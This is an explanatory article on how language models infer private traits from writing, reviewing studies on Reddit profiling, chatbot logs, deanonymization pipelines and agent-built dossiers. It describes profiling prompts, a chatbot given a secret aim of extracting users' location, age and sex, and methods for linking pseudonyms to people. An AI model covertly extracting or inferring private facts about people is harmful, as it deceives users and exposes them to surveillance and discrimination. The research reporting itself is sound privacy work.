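# How language models infer private facts about people from their writing

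## Why a model can reveal a private fact it never saw

Attribute inference means working out a personal trait, such as age, income or location, from text that may not state it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can do this with ordinary writing, including forum comments, reviews and messages to the chatbot. They can do it even when their training data contained nothing about the writer.

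*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined comment under a Reddit post about commuting. The writer complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". To make a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change. The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, reasoning that drivers there in particular make hook turns. GPT-4 could infer this without any earlier information about the writer because other people had written about Melbourne's roads.

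Two years earlier, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) had listed this as the sixth of 21 risks. The group, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, marked it "anticipated", meaning that more work was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances it mattered. They argued that a model can be right about a person "purely based on correlational data about other people", which could happen when it tries to predict a user's gender, race, sexual orientation, income or religion from what they type. Researchers were already using tweets to predict political orientation, age and relapses into addiction, and a message to a chatbot may reveal as much as a tweet.

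Keeping a fact private protects a person only partly if a model can infer it from what other people disclose. Weidinger and colleagues call this a collective privacy problem, a term they take from debates about social networks. Each person who discloses a trait alongside their writing or contacts slightly strengthens the correlation between them, which reduces the privacy of people who disclosed nothing. Sometimes the inference needs very little information about those people. One study the group cites predicted sensitive facts from whom a user followed on Twitter.

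The fifth risk on the same list, the leaking of memorized data, looks similar to the victim. A model has memorized training text if it has stored the text in a form it can later reproduce. Weidinger and colleagues marked this risk "observed". Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and an estimated 0.1% or more of the outputs sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were text copied verbatim. The two harms "differ entirely in their root cause", they wrote. A model can leak a private fact only if the fact is in its training data, but inference needs only a text to work from, which, as Staab and colleagues point out, can be any text that anyone gives the model. They also searched for memorized passages in the Reddit comments on which they tested nine models, and found only a few common web addresses and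 quotations. Verbatim recall is therefore unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, which reached 85% on the first guess.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) studied what models produce when a name is the only cue. In tests with 303 EU residents, GPT-4o produced 11 kinds of personal detail, including hair color and sexual orientation, with at least 60% accuracy. Memory and inference are hard to separate here because a name may appear in the training data alongside facts about its owner, but the name alone also hints at sex, language and region. Staufer and Morehouse used made-up names as a baseline without memory, but they could not fully rule out the effect of such hints.

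### Inference as updating on evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, describes what happens in the Melbourne case:

P(trait | text) ∝ P(text | trait) × P(trait)

P(trait) is the share of people who have the trait, which is the best guess before reading anything. P(text | trait) is the probability that someone with the trait would write this text. Multiplying the two for each possible value of the trait (Melbourne, Leeds, Toronto) and scaling the products to add up to one gives P(trait | text), the probability of the trait after reading the text.

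The writer supplies only the text. The estimate of P(text | trait) comes from other people's writing, such as posts by people who complained about their commute and also mentioned where they lived. A language model learns much of this in training, because predicting the next word well across an enormous body of writing depends partly on knowing who tends to write what. The formula describes how much any reader who knows the population well enough can infer from a text, though the model may not perform that calculation internally.

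Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 person in 20 has some trait. A cue is a word, habit of phrasing or topic that is more common among people with the trait. This one appears in the writing of 40% of people with the trait and 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait and 20 of them show the cue, while 95 of the other 950 also show it. Seeing the cue therefore raises the probability that a writer has the trait from 5% to about 17% (20 of 115), so guessing that the writer has it would still usually be wrong.

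The guess improves quickly with more cues. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and each independent cue of this strength multiplies them by four. Two cues raise the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%, and three raise them to 64 to 19, or about 77%. A writer checking the text sentence by sentence would not see any of the three cues as a disclosure.

At 77%, the inference would also often be wrong. Among 100,000 people with these proportions, 320 holders and 95 non-holders would show all three cues, and an adversary (anyone who uses a model to infer traits that the writer did not mean to reveal) could not use the cues alone to tell the two groups apart. Another 4,680 holders would lack at least one of the cues.

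The cues are independent in this calculation only if seeing one doesn't make another more likely, both among holders and among non-holders. Real cues rarely meet this condition, since someone who uses one word of a local slang probably uses others. If the three cues always appear together, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 17%. If each later cue is only one and a half times as common among holders as among non-holders once the earlier ones are known, the odds come to 9 to 19, or about 32%. In either case, an adversary who multiplied the odds by four for each cue would still arrive at 77%, which is far too high. Dependence can also help the adversary. If holders combine cues that other people use only separately, the combination is stronger evidence than the individual cues suggest.

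In the hook turn example, by contrast, a single cue provides nearly all the evidence. To use invented numbers again, if 1 commenter in 1,000 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 10,000 times as likely as people elsewhere to mention waiting for a hook turn, then a commenter who mentions it has about a 91% chance of living in Melbourne.

Researchers were inferring private traits from online traces well before large language models. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel fitted regression models to the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their best-known result concerned sexual orientation. Given one gay and one straight man picked at random, the model scored the gay man higher 88% of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 75%. Science News reported that the computer correctly identified gay men 88% of the time, but this measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic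 curve, reflects an easier task than finding gay men in a population where they are a minority. Fewer than 5% of the gay men had liked anything explicitly about orientation, and the predictions relied on popular Likes such as Britney Spears and "Desperate Housewives", which The Journalist's Resource described as moderately indicative. Work on writing itself was narrower. The PAN contests in author profiling, which began in 2013, dealt mainly with age and gender, according to Rosso in *Author Profiling at PAN*. A systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation, and they used material such as Likes, friendship networks and photographs, not prose. Each new trait required new labeled examples. A general-purpose language model removes that step, which is why Staab and colleagues see a lower barrier for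 adversaries.

### Why defenses against memorization do not stop it

Developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated copies of a text from the training data (deduplication), because models memorize repeated text more readily. They can also delete a person's records before training, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" them. None of these methods does much to prevent the Melbourne guess. Deduplication still leaves one copy of every different page about the city's traffic. Deleting everything the commenter ever posted still leaves other Melburnians' mentions of hook turns. And the comment that reveals the writer's location is in the prompt, which the model receives after training is over.

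Differential privacy is a more serious candidate, since it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states the condition as

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

where K is a computation with some randomness in it, D and D′ are any two data sets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11. The computation can be the training of a model: *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) counts a model trained on sensitive data among the kinds of release that the definition covers.

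Dwork illustrates the limits of this promise with an example. An analysis of medical data shows that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise as a result. They would rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her if she quits smoking. Differential privacy is designed to allow this kind of harm, because a study that could not teach anyone about smokers would be pointless. The commenter is in Mary's position, because a model can learn the link between mentioning hook turns and living in Melbourne without the commenter's data, just as the study can find the link between smoking and cancer without Mary's.

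Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, restate the guarantee in terms of Bayes' rule. They compare what an adversary believes after seeing a result computed with Alice's data and after seeing the same result computed without it. Differential privacy keeps those two beliefs close. Their proof implies that the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 1.22 at ε = 0.1. But differential privacy doesn't limit how far both beliefs move from the adversary's initial belief. An insurer that knew nothing about smoking and lung disease may revise its view of Alice drastically whether or not her data was included.

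A stricter definition of privacy would not protect the commenter. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general once the adversary has outside information. They give the example of someone who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then discloses Gross's height to that person, even if it doesn't contain her data. They wrote that the obstacle is "usefulness itself", but conceded that the adversary in their proof is arguably contrived. Attribute inference doesn't require a contrived adversary, because the outside information is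 simply the text that the person wrote.

Differentially private training may still weaken inferences that depend on very few people. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the bound loosens to e^(cε) for a group of c people. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 2.7 for ten people, which still constrains what a model can learn from them. For 1,000 people it is e^100, which is no constraint. The model could therefore lose a phrase used only by one family, but it would keep the vocabulary of a large city.

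### Whether inference violates privacy

Some of the people who developed differential privacy deny that this kind of inference is a privacy problem. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) responds to an objection, made in a paper on the US census, that data released under differential privacy still allowed accurate guesses of voters' ethnicity from surname and address. Bun and colleagues reply that such a guess relies on a statistical relationship among name, place and ethnicity, and changes when the person moves house or takes a new name. They say that calling it a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

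This is a convincing defense of the Census Bureau, whose duty was to protect people's answers, because the guesses did not depend on any one person's answers. It settles less about the person whose trait is guessed. The letter concerns whoever publishes the statistics, while Weidinger and colleagues are worried about whoever applies them to an individual, such as an employer or a surveillance agency. A correct guess exposes something the person had kept private and can lead to discrimination. People who do not have the trait, like the 95 non-holders in the invented example, can face the same discrimination if the guess is wrong.

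Critics also dispute whether the science is sound. Weidinger and colleagues note that some trace the inference of private traits back to phrenology and physiognomy, the discredited practices of reading character from the skull and the face. They call tools that guess unobservable characteristics, such as sexual orientation from a portrait, "inherently prone to error", but cite others who think high accuracy is plausible before long. The objection is stronger against guessing orientation from a taste for certain television programs, because that correlation may not hold in another country or ten years later. It is weaker against guessing where someone lives from the phrase "hook turn", since living in a place explains the vocabulary and anyone can check the answer.

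The harm arises when someone uses a model to infer private facts, so Weidinger and colleagues also looked for remedies that apply at the point of use, such as preventing a model from making certain types of inference.

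## How accurately models profile people from ordinary text

Staab and colleagues made the first broad measurement of attribute inference by language models, using a method that takes no training and very little skill. They used a fixed prompt that casts the model as an expert investigator with years of experience in online profiling, sets up a guessing game, and lists one person's comments with their dates. The model reasons step by step about the content and the language, then gives three ranked guesses for each trait. The prompt lists the options for traits with set categories, such as income, but the model has to name a location without a list. The output is a set of pairs (location: Melbourne, sex: female) with the reasoning attached. Only the comments change from one person to the next, so an adversary can run the same prompt on thousands of profiles.

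The comments came from an archive of more than a billion Reddit posts, written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers kept only posts from 381 forums where they expected people to reveal personal traits. This left about 1.6 million users, from whom they drew profiles at random. The final set has 520 profiles and 5,814 comments, or about 11 comments per person. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for hard cases.

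For each label, the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the trait was to extract. They dropped every label with a certainty below 3, which left 1,066 of 1,184. At hardness 1, the writer states the trait outright, as in "I am 19 years old". In one hardness 5 example, which the researchers invented but modeled on real comments, the writer recalls being baptized with cup after cup of cold holy water. Afterwards, the writer's mother pushed them around some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. To infer that the place is Athens, a reader has to combine a baptism custom with the history of the Parthenon sculptures.

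GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2% (top-3 accuracy). Its first guess was right 97.8% of the time for sex and 86.2% for location. Income was its worst trait, at 62.5%, but some of those errors were small. GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" first when the label was "no income", and counting its second guess raised the figure to 87%. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 66% with 70 billion.

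Harder cues reduced GPT-4's accuracy less than one might expect. On the five traits with a published breakdown, it scored 85% at hardness 1, 84% at hardness 4, and 69% at hardness 5, where it got nine of only 13 labels right. The hardness 4 cases mostly required the labelers to look something up, such as a local drink, but GPT-4 could often supply the fact without a search.

GPT-4 was roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human labelers. Two people worked on the labels eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours, which would cost about $2,240 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20 (112 × 60 / 27.5 = 244). The time comparison favors GPT-4, because the script sent eight requests at once while the comparison assumes one person working alone. Per profile, the labelers needed about 13 minutes on average and GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds,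 which makes it roughly 40 to 150 times faster. The cost of under four cents per person probably matters more to an adversary than the speed.

For the memorization check mentioned earlier, the researchers gave the models the beginning of each of the 720 longest comments and asked them to continue it exactly. They could not run this check on Anthropic's Claude models.

A second comparison used labels the researchers had not made themselves. The PAN 2018 contest asked entrants to infer the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. GPT-4, with no training on the task, was right for 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90.2%. The best contest entry under the same conditions, a specialized system trained on 3,000 users, reached 82.2%. The eight-point gap is approximate because the researchers did not have the contest's test set and drew their 1,900 users from its training data.

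### What counts as a correct guess

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy is how often it agreed with labels assigned by two researchers, who did not confirm them with the Reddit users. The researchers labeled about a quarter of the data twice and agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on. But people who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake. If a labeler and GPT-4 both label a commenter on a programming forum as a man, the guess counts as correct even if the commenter is a woman.

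Almost four in five of the scored labels were also easy. By the published counts, 303 of the 1,066 were at hardness 1, where the writer states the trait outright, and 531 were at hardness 2, where a reader can extract it without much reasoning (someone who mentions "my wife" is married).

The bigger limitation is that the researchers scored only the traits that labelers could identify with enough certainty, about two of the eight per profile. The labelers found so few even though the forums included ones for Houston, breastfeeding and divorce, and their task was to assemble profiles that contained personal information. GPT-4's guesses about unlabeled traits weren't scored. The table below compares the number of correct guesses with the total of 520 profiles.

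| Trait | Scored labels | GPT-4 top-1 accuracy | Correct guesses as a share of all 520 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 53% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 38% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 29% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 18% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 15% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5% |

The last column is a lower bound, since some of the unscored guesses may have been right. It is still a better guide than 85.5% to the accuracy an adversary could count on for one of these profiles picked at random, and most Reddit users probably reveal less than people in forums chosen for this purpose. Wrong guesses also went uncounted where a label was missing, so a model could have made up an income for each of the 480 profiles without an income label and lost no points.

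A later test with better labels supports the original result, at least for age and sex. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users whose flair, a tag beside their username, gave their age and sex. They deleted comments that directly stated either trait and gave the rest to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, using Staab and colleagues' direct prompting method. GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time across the two traits. These users averaged 450 comments each, about 40 times as many as in the 2023 data, and an age range counted as correct if it contained the user's age. People who display their age and sex may be less careful than others about hiding them.

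### Tests on private chatbot histories

Messages to a chatbot feel more private than Reddit comments, which people write for the public. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. A model first removed every message it identified as an explicit self-description, such as "As a 25 year old woman". Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then guessed the three traits from the remaining messages.

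The filter was weaker for country than for the other two traits. Its instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not where someone lives. According to the methods section, the researchers tagged place names only for a separate count of disclosures, so a message that named the user's city could have passed the filter. Many of the Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

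Zaman and Garimella report their results as weighted F1, a score between 0 and 1. For women, precision is the share of users the model called women who were women, and recall is the share of all the women whom it identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision or low recall lowers F1. For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. For men, F1 was 0.84. Weighted F1 averages the groups in proportion to their size, and with 360 women and 697 men it comes to 0.76.

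| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B, weighted F1 | Conventional classifier, weighted F1 | Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 52% | 40% |

The researchers trained the conventional classifier on word frequencies, style and topics in the same histories. Llama-3.3-70B did better without such training, but the difference for age was small. For gender, its accuracy was only ten percentage points higher than labeling everyone a man would achieve.

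Reading more of a user's message history helped only a little. Llama-3.3-70B identified gender correctly for 73% of users from the first 5% of their messages, and reading the rest added only three percentage points. This fits the earlier point about dependent cues, since a user's hundredth question about code reveals little beyond what the first ten did.

The researchers found four recurring stereotypes in 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses. The model took technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. These stated reasons may not be what produced its answers, but they fit its mistakes well. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It failed to identify the country of a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis.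 Of the 124 guesses that named a country outside the study, 113 named the United States or Britain. The model placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or above in the right age bracket.

Some of these stereotypes may help a model guess correctly. If men in this group ask about Linux more often than women do, guessing "man" will be right more often than not. The guess will be wrong for the women who ask about Linux, and further messages on the subject will make it look better supported. Zaman and Garimella conclude that people who match the model's assumptions lose their privacy, while the others get a false profile. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference.

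Llama-3.3-70B dates from December 2024 and was well behind the best models of 2026. The researchers chose it because it did better than three smaller open models on all three traits, so a stronger model might well score higher, but it might also have the same stereotypes, since it would have learned from similar text.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-4's scores. Staab and colleagues withheld their Reddit dataset because it was too sensitive, and released 525 invented comments instead. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these in 2023. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts and comments, and reported scores of 71.2% for GPT-4o and 68.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be partly because a short comment gives any model only limited information. GPT-4 may also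 have had an advantage because it wrote the comments.

The scoring rules can matter more than the choice of model. Researchers who need public data often use SynthPAI, a collection of more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling people from speech, lists it among the main substitutes for real profiles. Yan and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy for GPT-4o on SynthPAI. Khan and colleagues measured 88.7% with the same model and basic method, but they used a filtered subset and accepted a correct country where the label named a city. These differences probably explain much of the 18-point gap. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and dataset have the same names.

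Newer models outperformed the alternatives in two related tests. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human annotators at inferring traits from 100 invented dialogues. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-5 inferred gender from usernames alone with 91% accuracy, compared with 84% for the better of two specialized systems. The best models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these. They may do better when a guess depends on obscure local knowledge, but they still can't infer a trait if the text contains no evidence of it.

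### Politics, health and sexual orientation

None of the eight traits in the 2023 study is as sensitive as political opinion, health or sexual orientation. Of these three, political opinion has been tested most directly. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats, in nearly equal numbers. From their arguments on non-political topics, GPT-4o inferred their party with an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. On Reddit, the F1 from non-political text was 0.799.

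Single texts were weak evidence, with an F1 of about 0.61 on both sites. Results improved when the researchers combined each user's texts and counted only those on which GPT-4o had reported the most confidence. Some topics, such as religion, were close to politics, but the results held up after the researchers filtered out texts with possible political content. Arguments about religion gave an F1 of 0.742 on Debate.org, while sports, music and fashion revealed less. The Reddit figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary voters, because the researchers inferred each user's party from well-received comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats and so tested committed partisans. Neither test included people who support no party.

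Zaman and Garimella used Llama-3.3-70B to profile 212 of their Indian participants from each person's ChatGPT history. The model inferred religion with a weighted F1 of 0.71, income with 0.56 and vote in the 2024 general election with 0.52.

The evidence on health is less direct. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had one model play 240 people seeking support from a chatbot, using profiles from a US health survey. GPT-5.4 then read the conversations and guessed 21 traits. It offered a guess for 43% of them, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right, so it recovered about a third of each profile. For past or present mental health conditions, it was right in 95% of the cases where it guessed. That result is weak evidence about ordinary writing, because the conversations were about mental health and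 the simulated users revealed such conditions far more often than patients did in real counseling transcripts (98% of conversations against 58%). A model also wrote the users' lines from the profiles, and it may have used cues that another model would recognize.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 guessed sexual orientation in 43 of the 240 conversations and was right in 40 of them, or 93%. Most people in a general health survey are straight, so a model that always guessed "straight" could come close to that figure without identifying any gay users. A convincing test would need real writing, self-reported orientation and separate results for gay and straight people. No such test of a current language model appears to have been published.

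## What changes when the model can ask questions or search the web

In the tests described so far, the model worked from a fixed text. An adversary can get more evidence by having the model ask the writer questions or search the web for the writer.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Staab and colleagues built a chatbot with the public task of being an engaging conversation partner and the secret task of extracting the user's place of residence, age and sex. After each message, the chatbot privately noted what it had inferred so far and the reason for what it would say next, then sent the user a friendly reply.

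Asking questions helps because the chatbot can choose which cues to look for. Suppose a user's first messages suggest that they most likely live in Melbourne or Toronto. Another hundred messages about cooking might not show which, but a question about their summer holiday plans probably would, since summer begins in December in Melbourne and in June in Toronto.

The researchers thought that a test on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. They gave the simulated users invented profiles and some of the hardest examples from the Reddit data, and told them not to reveal the private facts. In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 67.9% for sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time, 60.3% for location and 49.6% for age. For each of the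 three traits, this was 26 to 30 percentage points lower than GPT-4's accuracy on the Reddit profiles, though Staab and colleagues call the results similar.

A simulation can't show how real people would behave. They might notice that the chatbot was trying to extract personal information, and lie or leave, or they might reveal much more than the simulated users did, because nobody has told them to hide anything. GPT-4 may also be unusually good at reading cues that GPT-4 wrote. With only 20 profiles, each used about 11 times, a few easy ones could raise the average considerably. The 59.2% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the secret task, since people reveal things to ordinary chatbots too.

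### Linking a pseudonymous profile to a person

A combination of traits can identify a person. ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, according to earlier work cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a named person or to another account. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out the whole process, from reading the posts to confirming the match.

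In their main experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because these people had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their forum accounts. Before the test, they used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from those accounts.

The method has four stages. First, a language model condenses each person's posts into a short biography, which can include stated facts and inferred traits. A search then finds the 100 forum biographies closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile. Next, one model picks the most likely match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model examines any pair it selects in detail. Finally, the stronger model outputs a confidence level for the match, and the adversary keeps only matches above a chosen threshold.

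That level sets the balance between recall and precision. Recall is the share of people with an account to find who are matched to the right one, and precision is the share of proposed matches that are right. The best result was 68.3% recall at 90% precision, with 1,000 candidate accounts. If an adversary looked for 1,000 such people, the method would match about 683 correctly and 76 wrongly, and give no answer for the other 241. With all 89,000 candidates, recall fell to about 55%.

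| Method, with about 89,000 candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method without language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by meaning only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by reasoning models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method comes from a well-known attack that linked anonymized Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. For this test, it compared people on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Its near-zero score shows that a fixed formula works badly on unstructured prose, but is little evidence of how well human investigators would do. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognize the same signals, and that the models mainly change the cost.

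Small disclosures add up here, as they do in attribute inference. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, the researchers tried to link people's comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

All these tests had a right answer for every person. In practice, most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and every match proposed for them would be false. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

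precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

where π is the share of people who have an account to find, TPR is recall, FMR is the share of those people whom the method matches to the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people without an account whom it matches to someone anyway. Using Reddit histories that they had split in two, they estimated that recall would stay at about 9%, with 90% precision, even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match.

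That estimate is uncertain because the test was too small to confirm it. For the estimate to hold at those rates, the method could falsely match at most about one in a million of the people without an account (0.0001 × 0.09 / 9). The test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be several hundred in a million, and most of its matches would then be wrong.

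Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach with an agent, a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps. They gave it a description of a Hacker News user, without the user's name or account handles, and asked who the person was. It correctly named 226 of 338 people, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The descriptions kept employers and the names of people the user knew, so the agent could often search for stated facts instead of relying on inferred traits. The researchers acknowledge that these users were much easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym.

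A smaller test involved people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged 9 of the names to be right, though they could not fully verify them. Earlier work on the same interviews had shown how a description of a project can lead to a published paper. Identifying someone this way is closer to looking them up than to inferring a trait.

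Memorization may also have helped. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models' training data includes Hacker News and Reddit, but not LinkedIn. But they point out that results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which memorization alone would not explain.

### Compiling a dossier on a named person

A search can also begin with only a name and enough detail to tell the person apart from others who share it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that starts this way and writes a dossier on the person from sources that anyone can query online. These sources include commercial databases and services that search old data leaks, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the Russian site SecurityLab's account of the study.

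Antipov reports that about 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and that 89 read their whole dossier and completed a survey. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The 89 volunteers rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the potential for harm was high. About 80% found at least one fact in their dossier that they thought would be extremely hard to discover.

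Paleka and colleagues then compared the agent with professional investigators. According to Antipov, three investigators, charging an average of $72 an hour, worked on 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and lives of seven volunteers. They could use paid databases and AI tools. After about four hours per case, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70.

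The comparison was small, and it favored the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which are normal parts of their job. The survey suggests a similar saving, but its evidence is weaker because few of the volunteers would have known how long an investigation takes. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At $72 an hour, that comes to $2,160, about 22 times the agent's cost.

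The agent inferred some of its most striking findings. It worked out one volunteer's home address from a family email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. The volunteer told the researchers, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet." In another dossier, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped, which exposed an affair. It also inferred people's time zones from when they saved changes to software.

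Other findings probably came from something already on record. One dossier gave the date when a volunteer's father disappeared from the family home, and the town. Few of the volunteer's friends knew about it, but a model could not infer an exact date from someone's writing, so the agent must have found the date in a source or calculated it from one. The agent also guessed web addresses to find pages that an ordinary search would miss, which is still a way of looking things up. Neither the accuracy ratings nor the comparison with investigators separates inferred facts from retrieved ones, so they can't show how good the agent is at inference alone.

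A long dossier can be mostly accurate and still contain damaging mistakes. Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were uncertain, Antipov writes. The agent took a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, to be a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that person said could end a career. Participants or researchers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

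Paleka and colleagues argue that cost has always protected privacy online, because investigating the average person was never worth the effort. The US legal term for this kind of protection is practical obscurity, which means that information is public but hard to gather. At the prices in the comparison, investigating 1,000 people would cost $284,000 with professionals and $16,000 with the agent. An employer or a government could afford to spend $16,000 on investigating people it had no particular reason to suspect.

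### Naming the author of a single text

A model may be able to identify someone without searching the web if it was trained on their other writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing to compare with the text.

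The largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did all the experiments on these reviews himself so that his colleagues never saw them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, correctly identified the reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, compared with 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 22.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

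The models could not have memorized these reviews, but the result still depends on what they learned about the reviewers in training. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 only each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. The model seems to use what it learned about a person's work and style to infer that an unfamiliar text fits that person. That knowledge can be much less exact than memorized text, since the model doesn't have to reproduce anything the person wrote.

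ICML reviewers are therefore unusually exposed, because they publish in the field they review, often prolifically, and their papers are online. Much of the models' success may also come from associating researchers with their topics. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 received five keywords on each paper's topic and named two researchers who worked on that problem. At least one of the two was a coauthor for 12% of the papers. The figure rose to 53% when the model received the title and abstract, and to 76% when it received the full text and named the author directly.

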